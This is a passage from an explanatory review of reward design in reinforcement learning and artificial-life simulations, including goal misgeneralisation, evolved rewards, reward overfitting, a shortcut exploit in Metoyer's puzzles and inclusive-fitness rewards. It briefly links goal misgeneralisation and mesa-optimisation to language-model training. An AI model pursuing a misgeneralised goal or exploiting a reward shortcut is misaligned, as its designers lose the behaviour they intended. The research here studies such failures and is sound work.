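In the coin game, however, the reward was correct and the agent's policy acquired the wrong goal, whereas a shielded animal has a sound policy but inherits the wrong reward. The coin agent's proxy also earned reward throughout training, while a shielded judgement can persist without bringing any benefit. Because the animal keeps learning from its bad judgement, its behaviour can get worse even if the world stays the same. An agent whose weights are fixed shows its misplaced goal only when conditions change.

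Ackley and Littman could also read the inherited judgements directly from the evaluation weights. Researchers usually have to infer a trained agent's goal from what it does. This is one reason people debate mesa-optimisation, the idea that training can produce a model with its own objective.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, inferred goals in this way for 108 agents trained in mazes. Each agent learned to reach an object of a particular shape and colour, such as a red cross, and 96 then trained on a second object, sometimes the same as the first. Brown and Young then tested the agents on 276 pairs of objects, placing both objects in a maze and recording which one each agent reached first. The choices were consistent enough that a single score for each object predicted which of the two an agent would reach more often in about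 90% of the pairs held back for testing. Shape usually influenced the choice more than colour did.

Preferences from the first stage of training persisted through the second, even for features that no longer earned reward. When the objects rewarded in the two stages shared a feature, agents came to value that feature more and learned much less about the new ones. For example, if an agent learns to head for red things by training on a red cross, it collects most of the reward as soon as it starts training on a red ring, so the second stage teaches it little about rings. This resembles shielding, because behaviour that already works protects an old preference from correction. Reversing the order of the two stages could also change the agent's final preferences considerably.

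Brown and Young point out that language models also go through several stages of training, some intended to shape their values. Brown and Young's agents only moved through small mazes, so the experiment is weak evidence about how long early preferences last in a language model.

One way to counter the problem is to look for situations where the proxy fails. Suppose the coin is away from the right-hand end in one training level out of a hundred. An agent that always runs to the end still gets 99% of the possible reward, and training to maximize average reward may not improve it further. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) instead uses regret, the gap between the agent's reward and the best possible reward in the same level. Training then concentrates on the levels with the largest gap, which here are those where the coin is not at the end.

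The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training comes close to the highest average reward, but not when it comes close to the smallest worst-case regret. In grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were less prone to the problem than training on randomly varied levels, although they did not always find the policy that the theory requires. They also depend on being able to generate levels that expose the wrong goal. Similarly, Ackley and Littman's animals would have needed enough young without the inborn avoidance of carnivores that a liking for carnivores killed them before it could spread.

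## When the obvious reward fails: two cases

Ackley and Littman used natural selection to determine what their animals found good. Most designers of learning agents have to decide this themselves, and the obvious choice is to reward whatever counts as success, such as food or energy. In two small experiments, this choice failed for nearly opposite reasons. In one, the reward matched what the designers wanted, but the agents couldn't learn well from it. In the other, the agents learned the behavior that was rewarded, and their population almost died out.

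### Food, water and 3,240 rewards

Singh and colleagues defined the optimal reward function as the one that gives the highest average fitness, so designing a reward becomes a search. The designer fixes a learner, a fitness function and a set of environments, gives copies of the learner different reward functions, runs each copy for a full lifetime, and keeps the reward function whose learners had the highest average fitness. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) point out in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that the chosen reward function can never do worse than one that copies the fitness function, because that one is among the candidates.

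Singh and colleagues tried this in a 6-by-6 grid that walls with gaps divide into four rooms. One corner always has food and another always has water. The agent can move in four directions, eat or drink, although moves sometimes fail. Eating relieves its hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds one to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. After a drink, thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step, so a drink lasts about ten steps on average. The agent therefore has to keep going back to the water to eat.

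The food and water stay in the same corners throughout an agent's life but can move for the next agent, which gives 12 possible arrangements. The agent senses its position, hunger and thirst, so its table of learned values covers 144 situations with six actions in each. The reward function depends only on hunger and thirst, and four numbers define it. Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 sets of these numbers, all between −1 and 1, over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. For each reward function, they tried several learning rates and exploration rates and kept the best result.

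| Reward function | Hungry and thirsty | Hungry, not thirsty | Fed but thirsty | Fed, not thirsty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple reward for food | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Best reward found | −0.05 | −0.01 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Many of the reward functions did better than any that depended on food alone. The best one also took account of thirst, even though thirst has no direct effect on fitness. Agents are hungry almost all the time, so the two values for hungry agents matter most here. Singh and colleagues define the thirst penalty as the difference between them:

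(−0.01) − (−0.05) = 0.04

Every reward function that beat the best food-only reward penalized thirst. Fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04, and only penalties in a narrow range around that value gave any advantage. Some other reward functions kept agents free of thirst for far more of their lives, but those agents ate too rarely to achieve high fitness.

A rough calculation, which ignores failed moves and discounting, shows how a larger penalty can have this effect. When the food and water are as far apart as possible, the walk between them takes 16 steps. An agent that sets out after a drink has a 0.9¹⁶, or about 19%, chance of arriving before it gets thirsty. If it does, it can eat about ten times before thirst returns. That averages about 1.9 meals per trip, for a total reward of about 0.9 at 0.5 per meal. If the agent turns back whenever it gets thirsty, it walks about eight thirsty steps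 on an average trip. At 0.04 per step, the penalties total about 0.3, so the trip is worthwhile. At 0.2 per step, they total about 1.6, and the agent gets more reward by staying at the water and drinking.

With no thirst penalty, the agent has the opposite problem and is slow to learn to drink. It eventually learns from a food reward alone, because drinking leads to meals, but Q-learning needs many trips to carry value back from the meal to the drink. With a thirst penalty, the agent gets immediate feedback that drinking helped.

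The simple reward for food, with zero for everything else, did very poorly. Singh and colleagues suggest that this is because the agent explores less without negative rewards. Its estimates start close to zero, so a small negative reward makes each action it tries look worse than those it hasn't tried yet, and it goes on to try the others.

### Why a limited learner can need a different goal

Singh and colleagues also built a world in which the agent finds food in two boxes. A closed box normally contains food, but the food escapes unless the agent eats it immediately after opening the box. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps, so it could not gain any fitness in that time. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave −0.05 for most hungry steps but only −0.01 when a box was half open. Agents with this reward learned to open the empty boxes,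 so they could eat the food as soon as it appeared. To someone watching only the first half of their lives, this behaviour would probably have looked like play.

An agent with unlimited time and a perfect learning method would not need such help. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested this idea by changing how far ahead an agent could plan. Their agent lives in a grid of three dead-end corridors, one of which has a worm at the end. Whenever the agent eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of another corridor. The designers want it to eat as many worms as possible, but a reward for eating can guide the agent only when the worm is within the distance it can plan ahead. Otherwise all moves look equally good, and it wanders at random.

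Sorg and colleagues therefore added a reward for doing something the agent hadn't done recently:

R = βₑ × (1 if the agent has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β꜀ × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same situation, and the two β values set the weight of each part. This bonus makes the agent search the corridors systematically. It made no difference to agents that could not plan at all, or to agents that could plan eight or more steps ahead, far enough to reach any worm. It helped agents between these extremes a great deal, in some cases at least as much as two extra steps of planning. Sorg and colleagues conclude that designers should often give agents goals that differ from their own, and that the best choice depends on each agent's limits.

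The bonus mattered even more in a version where the agent could plan far ahead but could see a worm only when it was on the same square. Singh, Lewis and colleagues report the average number of worms eaten in a life of 10,000 steps:

- about 1.1 with a reward for eating alone
- 60.5 with random movement
- 408.7 with the best mix of rewards.

The agents rewarded only for eating did worse than random movers because their faulty model of the world led them to expect food where they had found it before, and they got stuck. The best reward mix gave the novelty bonus nearly seven times as much weight as eating. Sorg and colleagues found that, in longer runs, even agents with this reward ate at only about 65% of the rate of an agent that kept track of the corridors it had already checked.

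The novelty bonus worked because it changed what the agent was trying to do, and kept doing so for the agent's whole life. Engineers often use shaping rewards, which are designed to speed up learning without changing which policy is best. Such a reward would not have been enough here because, given the agent's faulty model, the best policy for a food-only reward was the problem.

A reward that discourages agents from entering places where their predictions keep failing can work in more than one environment. Sorg and colleagues tested agents in a world with a dark room, where the agents could not tell two squares apart, and in another where a fan blew them off course. In both worlds, the best rewards led agents to avoid such places by taking a longer route. With the dark-room reward, agents in the windy world still ate at about 97% of the rate they reached with the reward tuned for that world.

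### Rewards that fit only one learner

Singh and colleagues checked their reward functions one by one, which quickly becomes impractical as the number of possibilities grows. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, instead evolved small programs that calculated a reward, and selected them by how much their learners ate in the hungry-thirsty world. With only hunger and thirst as inputs, the best evolved program beat the best of the 3,240 reward functions, because it could use values that weren't on the original list. Adding the agent's position as an input improved the result slightly. Adding up to four random numbers as distractions slowed the search relatively little.

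A fuller study, *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (Niekum, Barto and Spector, 2010), found only slight gains when the world stayed the same, and larger gains when the world changed or the agents had short lives. This fits the idea that extra rewards mainly make up for a lack of time to learn.

A reward that makes up for one learner's weaknesses may not suit another. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, tested this in a version of the hungry-thirsty world with 200-step episodes. They ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well a Q-learning agent did with each, then changed the agent's discount factor or learning rate and ranked them again. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, agreement was only 0.04 to 0.12. With one reward function, the agent was fed for an estimated 5,000 to 20,000 steps over all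 of training at a discount factor of 0.99, but for 87,000 to 102,000 at 0.8.

The thirst penalty did not carry over either. With a discount factor of 0.99, the best reward function in Booth and colleagues' version gave −0.05 to every hungry agent and 0.5 to every fed one, whether or not it was thirsty. For two of the four learning algorithms they compared, the best of 107 candidate reward functions simply rewarded food. The penalty of 0.04 was therefore best for one type of learner living one long life in a particular grid. Other agents that have to balance food and water may need a different value or none.

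Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning an hour to design a reward for this task. They looked for overfitting, which here means choosing a reward that suits one learning algorithm but does badly with others. Twenty-two people tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easier layouts. Of these, 15 had rejected an earlier reward that did much better with at least one standard algorithm.

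Sixteen of the 30 participants also made a more basic mistake, submitting rewards that would lead even a perfect learner to do the wrong thing in some layouts. One person gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty, and −1 for being both. An agent adds up its rewards over time, so its best policy was to stand at the water and drink forever, even though the ranking of the four states may look sensible. Thirst lowered a hungry agent's reward by 1.3, more than 30 times the best value in Singh and colleagues' search. At some point, 83% of participants ranked states this way, but only 30% remarked on how rewards accumulate.

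*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses this kind of confusion mathematically. It distinguishes the reward of a state from its value, which also depends on what the state makes possible later. Being at the water can be valuable to a hungry agent even if it brings no reward. A designer who rewards it turns a means into an end. A small reward can help a slow learner find the food, but a large one can lead the agent to stay at the water instead of going on to the food.

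Tools can help people notice such mistakes. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how well a reward function agrees with a person's preferences between examples of behaviour. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), Muslimani and colleagues gave it to 11 people choosing between rewards for the hungry-thirsty task. It raised their rate of choosing rewards that produced good policies by 41%. Designing a reward from scratch remained laborious even with this tool. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), people who had it revised their designs 40 times.

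### Agents that learned not to mate

A good enough learner can discover the value of drinking because drinking eventually helps the agent that drinks, but having offspring may never help the parent. *Learning benefits evolution if sex gives pleasure* (Griffioen, Smit and Eiben, 2008) shows how this can affect a population whose members learn from their own energy.

The simulation starts with 500 agents on a 200-by-200 grid with 8,000 edible plants and 10,000 poisonous ones. Eating a poisonous plant drains twice as much energy as an edible plant provides. Agents die when they run out of energy or reach the age of 7,300 steps. From the age of 1,000 steps, they can mate with a nearby agent that agrees. The simulation doesn't select parents or replace dead agents, so the population can grow, shrink or die out.

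Each agent inherits a decision tree with preferences for certain actions and also learns preferences that it does not pass on. The obvious reward for an action is the energy the agent gains or loses, since agents need energy to live. But when agents mate, each parent gives a third of its energy to the child. An agent with 900 units, for example, immediately loses 300, and nothing the child does later adds to the parent's reward. Mating was usually the most heavily punished action, so the agents learned to avoid it.

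| How the population adapted | What happened |
|---|---|
| Evolution alone | Died out after about 1,000 steps |
| Evolution, with learning from energy | Almost gone by step 15,000 |
| The same, but with a reward of 0 for mating | Survived |
| The same, but with a reward of 10,000 or 1,000,000 for mating | Survived, and generally did better with the higher reward |

The agents that learned from energy mated about once every 3,000 steps, but their average age was about 1,000 steps. They mated only because each had to try it before learning that it used energy, and because they sometimes chose actions at random.

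Griffioen and colleagues solved the problem by giving mating a fixed reward, regardless of how much energy it used. They compare this to sexual pleasure in animals. Even a reward of zero was enough, because every other action except eating had a negative reward.

The result for evolution alone is less informative than it may seem, because selection had almost no time to improve the agents. The starting agents were at most 365 steps old, so none could mate before about step 635, and the whole population had died by about step 1,000.

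More surprisingly, evolution didn't rescue the agents that learned from energy, even though any agent that kept mating would have left more offspring. The agents' design probably prevented this. Inherited preferences only affected the choice among actions with positive learned values, so an inborn preference for mating had no effect once an agent had learned a negative value for mating. The reward function was also the same for every agent and could not evolve, unlike the inherited judgements of Ackley and Littman's animals. Griffioen and colleagues suggest encoding the reward for mating in the genes so that evolution can find a suitable value.

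More time or a better learning algorithm would probably have helped the thirsty agents, but here either would have made things worse, because agents would have given up mating sooner. Singh, Lewis and colleagues quote a related argument by Samuelson and Swinkels about why people value things like food and sex for their own sake. An agent that fully understood the world would do best by trying only to have as many descendants as possible, but an agent without that understanding does better if it also values eating and sex. Griffioen and colleagues' agents valued energy but neither sex nor descendants, so even full understanding would not have given them a reason to mate.

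Learning also protected agents that were badly adapted. During the first 1,000 steps, the learners often did nothing, which saved energy. They chose edible plants about as often as agents in the other populations, so eating better doesn't explain their survival. Griffioen and colleagues then made the poison milder, so that a poisonous plant took away only as much energy as an edible one provided. Evolution alone could then sustain a population, and its agents came to choose edible plants sooner and stored more energy than the learners did.

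In the milder world, poor eaters that could not learn died sooner, and their genes died with them. Poor eaters that could learn survived longer, so selection removed their genes more slowly, which researchers call the hiding effect. It is related to shielding, where good inborn behaviour protects bad inherited judgements, but here learned behaviour protected poor inborn feeding. In the harsher world, the same protection sustained a population that would otherwise have died out.

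### What automated reward design confirms and changes

Language models can now write reward functions as code. *R²E* (2026) describes Eureka, an influential system in which a language model writes a reward function, an agent trains on it, and the model uses the results to write a better one. *RF-Agent* (2026) arranges the attempts in a tree. It gives the language model details such as success rates and the size of each part of the reward during training, and can prompt it for a completely different design with a higher task score. Like Singh and colleagues' search, these systems test rewards on learning agents and score them with a separate measure of success. But they can search a far larger range of rewards, and the language model can use prior knowledge of the task instead of random changes.

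Training an agent on every candidate reward takes a lot of computation. *EvoNav* (2026), which designs rewards for robot navigation, therefore rejects poor candidates using simple rules and then small stand-in models, and trains full policies only in the last stage. Booth and colleagues' rankings suggest that this approach might reject a reward that works badly for the small model but would have worked well for the full one.

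*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) goes further by having the language model also write the measure of success from a description of the task. This saves work when success is hard to define, but it removes a safeguard. In the hungry-thirsty world, a reward that led agents to drink forever scored badly because the designers measured success separately, by counting meals. If a language model misunderstands the task, it can make the same mistake in both the reward and the score used to check that reward.

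Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, returned to the older approach of searching over a few numbers, but with harder tasks. The agents had to solve grid puzzles with keys and doors. Besides the reward for solving a puzzle, they had four drives, satisfied by seeing something new, picking up an object, dropping one, or operating a door or box. Twelve numbers set how strong the drives were, how quickly events satisfied them, and how quickly they returned over time. Metoyer used 1,560 training runs to choose the numbers on two puzzles, then tested the best reward from the main search method on those puzzles and on a third not used in the search.

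With the drives, the success rate averaged over the whole of training rose from 29% to 84% on one of the original puzzles, and from 0.4% to 46% on the new one. This supports Sorg and colleagues' finding that a reward can remain useful in a different environment, although the evidence comes from a single new puzzle. A hand-designed reward that responded specifically to the key and the locked door reached 77% on the new puzzle, so a designer who knew which events mattered could still beat the general-purpose drives.

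Metoyer then retrained agents with the same reward on one of the original puzzles, but added a free action that satisfied all the drives at once. Average success fell from 83% to 14%, below the 29% that agents achieved without drives. An agent that used this action at the start of an attempt immediately received all the reward the drives could give in that attempt. Handling keys and doors then brought no further reward from the drives, so they no longer guided the agent towards the solution.

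Late in training, the agents chose the new action on about 8% of steps, less often than if they had picked randomly among their seven actions, so they had not become fixated on it. They seem mostly to have failed to learn the puzzle. The shortcut did not exist during the search, so the search could not have favoured rewards that resisted it. Metoyer recommends including foreseeable exploits when selecting a reward, but this helps only with shortcuts that someone has already thought of.

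## Evolving appetite, activity and fear

Griffioen and colleagues' agents gave up mating because evolution could not adjust their rewards. Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, let evolution set two rewards, one for eating and one for moving. Like Ackley and Littman's animals, their agents inherit what they find rewarding, learn how to behave, and live in a world where no program ranks them. But here the whole inheritance consists of two numbers, which makes it easy to see what evolved. At every step an agent receives

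reward = food weight × food eaten + 0.01 × movement weight × motor output

Both weights can take any value from −10 to 10. A positive food weight works like appetite. A negative movement weight works like fatigue, while a positive one makes moving rewarding in itself. The factor of 0.01 keeps the movement term from outweighing the food term, since an agent can move at every step but eats only occasionally.

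### From birth to offspring

A child receives 40% of its parent's energy, so a parent with 20 units gives it 8. The child appears near its parent in a walled room with up to 100 pieces of food. It inherits both weights with a random change to each. Most changes are around 0.02, but about one birth in 80 shifts a given weight by more than 1. The child inherits nothing its parent learned. Its policy starts as a neural network with random connections, so at first it moves at random.

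The network takes in touch, the distance to objects in front, and the agent's own speed and energy. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the network after every 1,024 steps. Living and moving together use roughly 0.002 to 0.003 units of energy per step, so a newborn agent uses 2 or 3 of its 8 units before its first update. Each piece of food provides 1 unit. If an agent has a positive food weight and bumps into food, the algorithm makes whatever the agent was doing more likely.

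At each step the agent also has a chance of reproducing and a chance of dying. The chance of reproducing rises with energy to a maximum of 0.0004, or once in 2,500 steps. The chance of dying rises when energy is low and grows exponentially with age. An agent whose weights lead it to eat well therefore tends to live longer and have more children. Reproduction uses some of the parent's energy, as it did in Griffioen and colleagues' world, but here it happens automatically, so these agents cannot learn to avoid it.

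### Appetite and restlessness

Kanagawa and Doya ran this world five times for about ten million steps each, or 300 to 400 generations. All the weights started close to zero. By the end, the food weight was positive for almost all agents in every run, and mostly above 4. Mutation without selection spread the weights in all directions, so selection produced the appetite.

The movement weight became slightly negative in three runs, which makes sense because every movement used energy. In the other two runs it became strongly positive, so agents received reward for driving around vigorously even when they found nothing to eat.

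Kanagawa and Doya suspect that this wasteful reward helps the young. A newborn gets no guidance from its food weight until it first eats, but a positive movement weight rewards it for moving from the start, which brings it into contact with food. The novelty bonus in Sorg and colleagues' worm world helped agents with limited foresight in a similar way. Once an agent can find food, the same reward becomes a distraction. Kanagawa and Doya propose letting rewards change between childhood and adulthood, which would also test their explanation. If it is right, agents should evolve a liking for movement that fades with age.

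Restlessness also depended on movement using little energy. In preliminary trials of about a million steps, populations survived in all ten runs at the chosen rates of energy use. When movement used 50% more energy, five populations in ten died out, and when it used twice as much, all of them did.

### When appetite hardly matters

Drives evolved very little where food was easy to get. When Kanagawa and Doya made the room a quarter smaller but kept the food supply the same, agents ate over four times as much per step. The food weight ended only slightly positive, and the movement weight showed no clear direction. An agent that bumps into enough food by accident can survive with almost any weights, so selection barely favors some weights over others.

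Food concentrated in the middle of the room had a similar effect. Children appear near their parents, so a child born near the food could eat well whatever its rewards were. When the cluster of food moved to another corner after every 1,000 pieces eaten, appetite evolved again. The movement weight was then mostly negative in all five runs, although agents ate about as much as in the original room. Kanagawa and Doya conclude that learning matters more when food moves, which favours rewards that save energy.

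Selection also did little to correct rewards for less important foods. When some of the food provided only a fifth of the usual energy, its reward weight drifted positive in some runs and negative in others. A dislike of poor food may help an agent concentrate on better food, but that doesn't explain why poisonous food, which drained energy, ended up with a positive weight in most runs. The agents survived because they found normal food more rewarding. An inherited liking can therefore persist even when it does harm, as long as a stronger drive keeps the agent fed.

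### Fear of predators

An animal cannot learn from being killed, so an inborn dislike of predators could be especially useful. Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, tested this in a larger world where prey eat plants and predators eat prey. Each animal inherits four weights:

reward = food weight × amount eaten + 0.01 × movement weight × motor output + 0.1 × prey weight × closeness of the nearest visible prey + 0.1 × predator weight × closeness of the nearest visible predator

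Motor output is now a fraction of its maximum, and closeness ranges from 0 (nothing in range) to 1 (contact). A prey animal's fear is a negative weight on the closeness of predators it sees. With a weight of −20, seeing a predator at a closeness of 0.5 reduces the animal's reward by 0.1 × 20 × 0.5 = 1 unit at every step. The sight of a predator is a proxy for danger, and the sensors cover only the 120 degrees in front of the animal, so it can end this penalty by turning its back, whether or not it escapes.

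A predator gains 60% of the energy of any prey it catches, usually 6 to 10 units. It needs about 250 units, or at least two dozen catches, to have a good chance of reproducing, while prey need only 20 to 30 units. As a result, prey went through 473 to 501 generations over 10.24 million steps, while predators went through only 47 to 59.

Both species evolved an appetite in the standard world. Prey evolved to like moving in all five runs, while predators, which have a greater need to save energy between catches, evolved to like it in some runs and dislike it in others. Fear was less consistent. In three runs, most prey evolved a negative weight for the sight of predators. In the other two, most prey found the sight of predators rewarding and the sight of other prey strongly so. The predators in these two runs evolved almost no interest in the sight of prey, perhaps because the prey came to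 them.

Kanagawa and Doya suggest that staying in groups can replace individual escape. To look for evidence, they traced the prey's family tree in one of the fearful runs. The tree split into two lineages at around five million steps. One lineage mostly liked the sight of predators and formed larger groups. Animals in the other, fearful lineage were more often alone and turned away more sharply when they saw a predator. The two lineages lived side by side for millions of steps, so grouping may be a workable defence, but the fearful lineage became the larger one between eight and nine million steps.

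Prey evolved stronger fear and a stronger liking for company when predators had larger mouths, which can catch prey over a wider angle. Unexpectedly, most predator populations with the largest mouths evolved a negative food weight, so eating reduced their reward. They could still feed because they ate any prey that touched their mouths. Kanagawa and Doya think this may have prevented overhunting. In a run they excluded from the main comparison, predators evolved a strong appetite, the prey population crashed, and the predators died out soon after two million steps. The predators' restraint in the other runs resembles that of Hamon and colleagues' agents, which left enough food for a patch to regrow.

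More food supported more predators, and the average number of prey fell. Even so, most prey in the world with the most food liked the sight of predators. When food was scarce, more prey avoided each other, probably because grouping also meant competing for food.

Fear did not evolve when Kanagawa and Doya replaced the predators with fixed pits that drained 10 units of energy from an animal that fell in. In all five surviving runs, animals came to like the sight of the pits. Food appeared at random but accumulated around the pits, so a pit became a sign of food, much as the lamp became a sign of the charger for Floreano's robot. Many animals died near the pits, but well-fed ones could survive three or four falls.

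Kanagawa and Doya take this as evidence that active hunters play a special part in the evolution of fear. But the comparison changes several things at once. Pitfalls are less deadly than hunters, attract food around them, stay still and don't multiply. Making the pits lethal, or clearing the food around them, would show whether hunting itself matters.

### What five runs can show

Five runs are enough to show that an outcome is possible and to detect a strong tendency. If appetite were equally likely to evolve in either direction, all five food weights would become positive only 1 time in 32. Getting the same result in several different worlds makes chance an even less likely explanation.

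These runs provide much less evidence about how often a variable outcome occurs. With three fearful runs out of five, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate extends from about 15% to 95%. The rate of restlessness in the earlier experiment, where two runs were restless, is similarly uncertain. Each run contains thousands of agents, but they share ancestors and live in the same world, so they are not independent tests. Small differences between conditions, such as two mouth sizes, could easily come from a few unusual lineages.

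The results also cover only populations that survived. In the world with the most food, Kanagawa and Doya needed 13 runs to get five surviving populations. If fearful and fearless populations died out at different rates there, leaving out the extinct ones would distort the comparison.

### Robots with inherited rewards

Doya had studied inherited rewards years earlier with Cyber Rodents, wheeled robots that recharge from battery packs and exchange genes by infrared. In *Darwinian embodied evolution of the learning ability for survival*, Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2007) had many virtual agents take turns controlling each robot, so that a large population needed only a few robots. An agent could reproduce only by mating, and its chance of having offspring depended on its energy when it mated. They evolved the agents in simulation, then transferred the results to two real robots.

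Doya and Taniguchi (2019), in *Toward evolutionary and developmental intelligence*, report that over 40 simulated generations, robots evolved different rewards for seeing a battery pack and for seeing another robot. Some colonies contained two types of robot. Foragers mated only when fully charged, while trackers tried to mate often, even with a low battery. The two types had distinct genes, and neither drove the other out. As with the two lineages of prey, robots sharing an environment did not converge on a single best set of drives.

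Evolution had a narrower role here than in Kanagawa and Doya's worlds, because the designers had already given the robots separate learning systems for foraging and mating. An inherited network switched between them. The evolved rewards were shaping rewards, like those in Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya's *Co-evolution of shaping rewards and meta-parameters in reinforcement learning*. They could help a robot learn more quickly how to find batteries, but an appetite for batteries did not have to evolve from scratch.

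### Rewards revised by experience

In these experiments, an agent keeps its inherited reward weights for life, but Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, revises them whenever a mother gives birth. Each simulated animal also inherits an expectation of how much reward of each kind it should have collected by a given age. The algorithm slightly raises a mother's weight for an activity if she has collected more reward from it than expected, or lowers it if she has collected less, and copies the new weight to her child. All the animals share one policy, so changing many animals' rewards gradually changes how the whole population behaves.

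Bailey tested this with useless coins. Collecting a coin initially brought a reward of 0.3, the same as the weight on food eaten. A few coins did no harm, but Bailey steadily increased the supply until animals with fixed rewards spent so much time collecting coins that their populations died out. The percentages below are the shares of 10 to 12 populations that survived.

| How the population could adapt | Coins increased more slowly | Coins increased faster |
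|---|---|---|
| Neither learning nor evolution | 0% | 0% |
| Learning with fixed rewards | 0% | 0% |
| Learning with revised rewards | 80% | 83% |
| Learning with revised rewards, and evolving bodies | 75% | 0% |

More learning could not save the animals with fixed rewards, because it only helped them collect coins. Revising the rewards raised the coin weight in some families at first, because plentiful coins brought more reward than expected. But mothers that collected many coins had fewer offspring, and families with falling coin weights took over. In the surviving populations with revised rewards, the average coin weight fell to 0.03 or 0.04.

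When bodies could evolve and the coin supply grew slowly, the animals became smaller and shorter-lived, their numbers rose sharply, and the population again collected nearly all the coins without dying out. With the faster increase, random changes to their bodies seem to have added to the strain before the rewards could adjust.

Bailey then made each coin provide energy and improve the chance of reproducing. The coin weight rose to its maximum of 1, and the weight for eating fell well below 0.3. When the coins were mildly poisonous, the coin weight fell almost to zero and 75% of populations survived. When the poison was stronger and became common faster, none of 12 populations survived. Experience can thus correct a bad reward, but only if the population survives long enough. The algorithm also cannot add a reward for an activity that the designer left out of the reward function, although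 a coin reward of only 0.001 grew when useful coins appeared.

### Rewards calculated from genes

Evolved rewards may never catch up with fitness, according to Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*. Every agent's surroundings include other agents, and as these change, so does the behaviour that leaves the most descendants. Abrantes and colleagues therefore skip the evolution of rewards and calculate a reward from the agent's genetic success. They call the method Evolution via Evolutionary Reward. At each step an agent receives

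reward = the sum, over all living agents, of the share of genes each has in common with it

An agent whose only living relatives are an identical twin and a child that shares half its genes receives a reward of 2.5: 1 for being alive itself, 1 for the twin and 0.5 for the child. When it dies, it gets a final reward for the copies of its genes that will exist afterwards, with later copies counting for less. The algorithm can't observe that future when the agent dies, so it estimates the final reward from how well the surviving relatives are expected to do.

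No animal could receive this reward, because calculating it requires knowing every individual's genes. Abrantes and colleagues say it is "given by God" and possible only in simulation. The agents also see how closely related their neighbours are, which animals have to work out from smell, appearance or where they grew up.

In the simpler of two grid worlds, agents gather food, attack each other and produce identical copies of themselves. They first learned to survive and to attack every agent they met. As they became better at finding food and had more offspring, they increasingly killed their own relatives. They then learned to spare kin, and life expectancy peaked. Finally, old agents that could no longer reproduce began letting younger relatives kill and eat them, which passed on their stored food. The population grew while average lifespan fell. Agents made this sacrifice because their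 reward counted genes rather than only their own energy.

Families trained this way quickly drove out families trained with CMA-ES, a standard evolutionary algorithm, when both shared a world. Abrantes and colleagues acknowledge that CMA-ES was not designed for worlds where the other agents also learn. They also used a denser version of their reward for the run that produced the self-sacrificing agents. Singh and colleagues' work suggests that even a reward that matches fitness may be hard for a limited learner to use.

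Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, studied the same idea in simpler games. Inclusive fitness counts an individual's effect on its relatives as well as its own success. Each agent receives its own payoff plus everyone else's, weighted by the share of genes they have in common. Suppose helping costs an agent 1 and gives its partner 3. A selfish agent never helps. If the partner shares three quarters of its genes, though, helping changes the agent's reward by 0.75 × 3 − 1 = 1.25, whatever the partner does. In general, helping pays when

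cost < shared genes × benefit

This is Hamilton's rule, which biologists use to explain why animals make sacrifices for relatives. Rosseau and colleagues tested it with 64 agents, one for every combination of six genes with two variants each. The agents could recognise one another but did not know how closely they were related. They still learned to help the partners the rule predicts, whereas agents rewarded only for their own payoffs helped nobody.

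One of these agents can cooperate with two others that are hostile to each other if it shares many genes with both but they share few with each other, so the agents do not form fixed teams. In another experiment, agents could not tell their partners apart and had to treat them all alike. The gene-based reward increased cooperation, especially when agents mostly met members of their own genetic group.

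For open worlds with births and deaths, Rosseau and colleagues have so far only proposed rewards. One, which matches the reward used by Abrantes and colleagues, increases with every living copy of an agent's genes. Another counts each distinct set of genes once, however many agents carry it. Extra copies would then help only by making extinction less likely, so a family would have less reason to keep growing once its survival was secure.

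## Choosing between hunger and thirst

Kanagawa and Doya's agents kept the same appetite throughout their lives, but an animal's needs for food and water rise and fall during the day. Researchers call the task of meeting both needs from separate places the two-resource problem. *The Long-Term Efficacy of "Social Buffering" in Artificial Social Agents* (2022) describes it as a standard and minimally complex way to study action selection. In that work, the two needs are energy and social contact rather than food and water.

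Working robots have a similar problem, because a robot that is recharging is not doing its job. In *Basic cycles, utility and opportunism in self-sufficient robots*, McFarland and Spier (1997) studied the resulting cycles of work and refuelling and a simple rule for choosing what to do next. The rule combines the size of each need with a cue, which measures how good the current opportunity is to satisfy that need.

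### Need multiplied by opportunity

In its usual form, the rule multiplies the strength of each need by the strength of its cue, and the agent acts on the need with the larger product. Suppose an agent has a hunger of 0.6 and a thirst of 0.4. It sees food in the distance, a cue of 0.5, and water close by, a cue of 0.9. The products are 0.30 for hunger and 0.36 for thirst, so the agent goes to the water.

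- Food: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30
- Water: 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36

The agent drinks, although it is hungrier than it is thirsty. This is opportunism, and it often saves a second trip.

The rule fails when there is nothing in sight. As Tyrrell points out in *Computational Mechanisms for Action Selection* (1993), an animal that is almost dead from thirst but sees no water gets a product of zero, so it has no reason to go looking. Adding the numbers instead causes the opposite problem, because an animal that has drunk its fill would still respond to every pool it passed. Tyrrell settled on a mixture:

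urgency = 0.95 × (need + need × cue)

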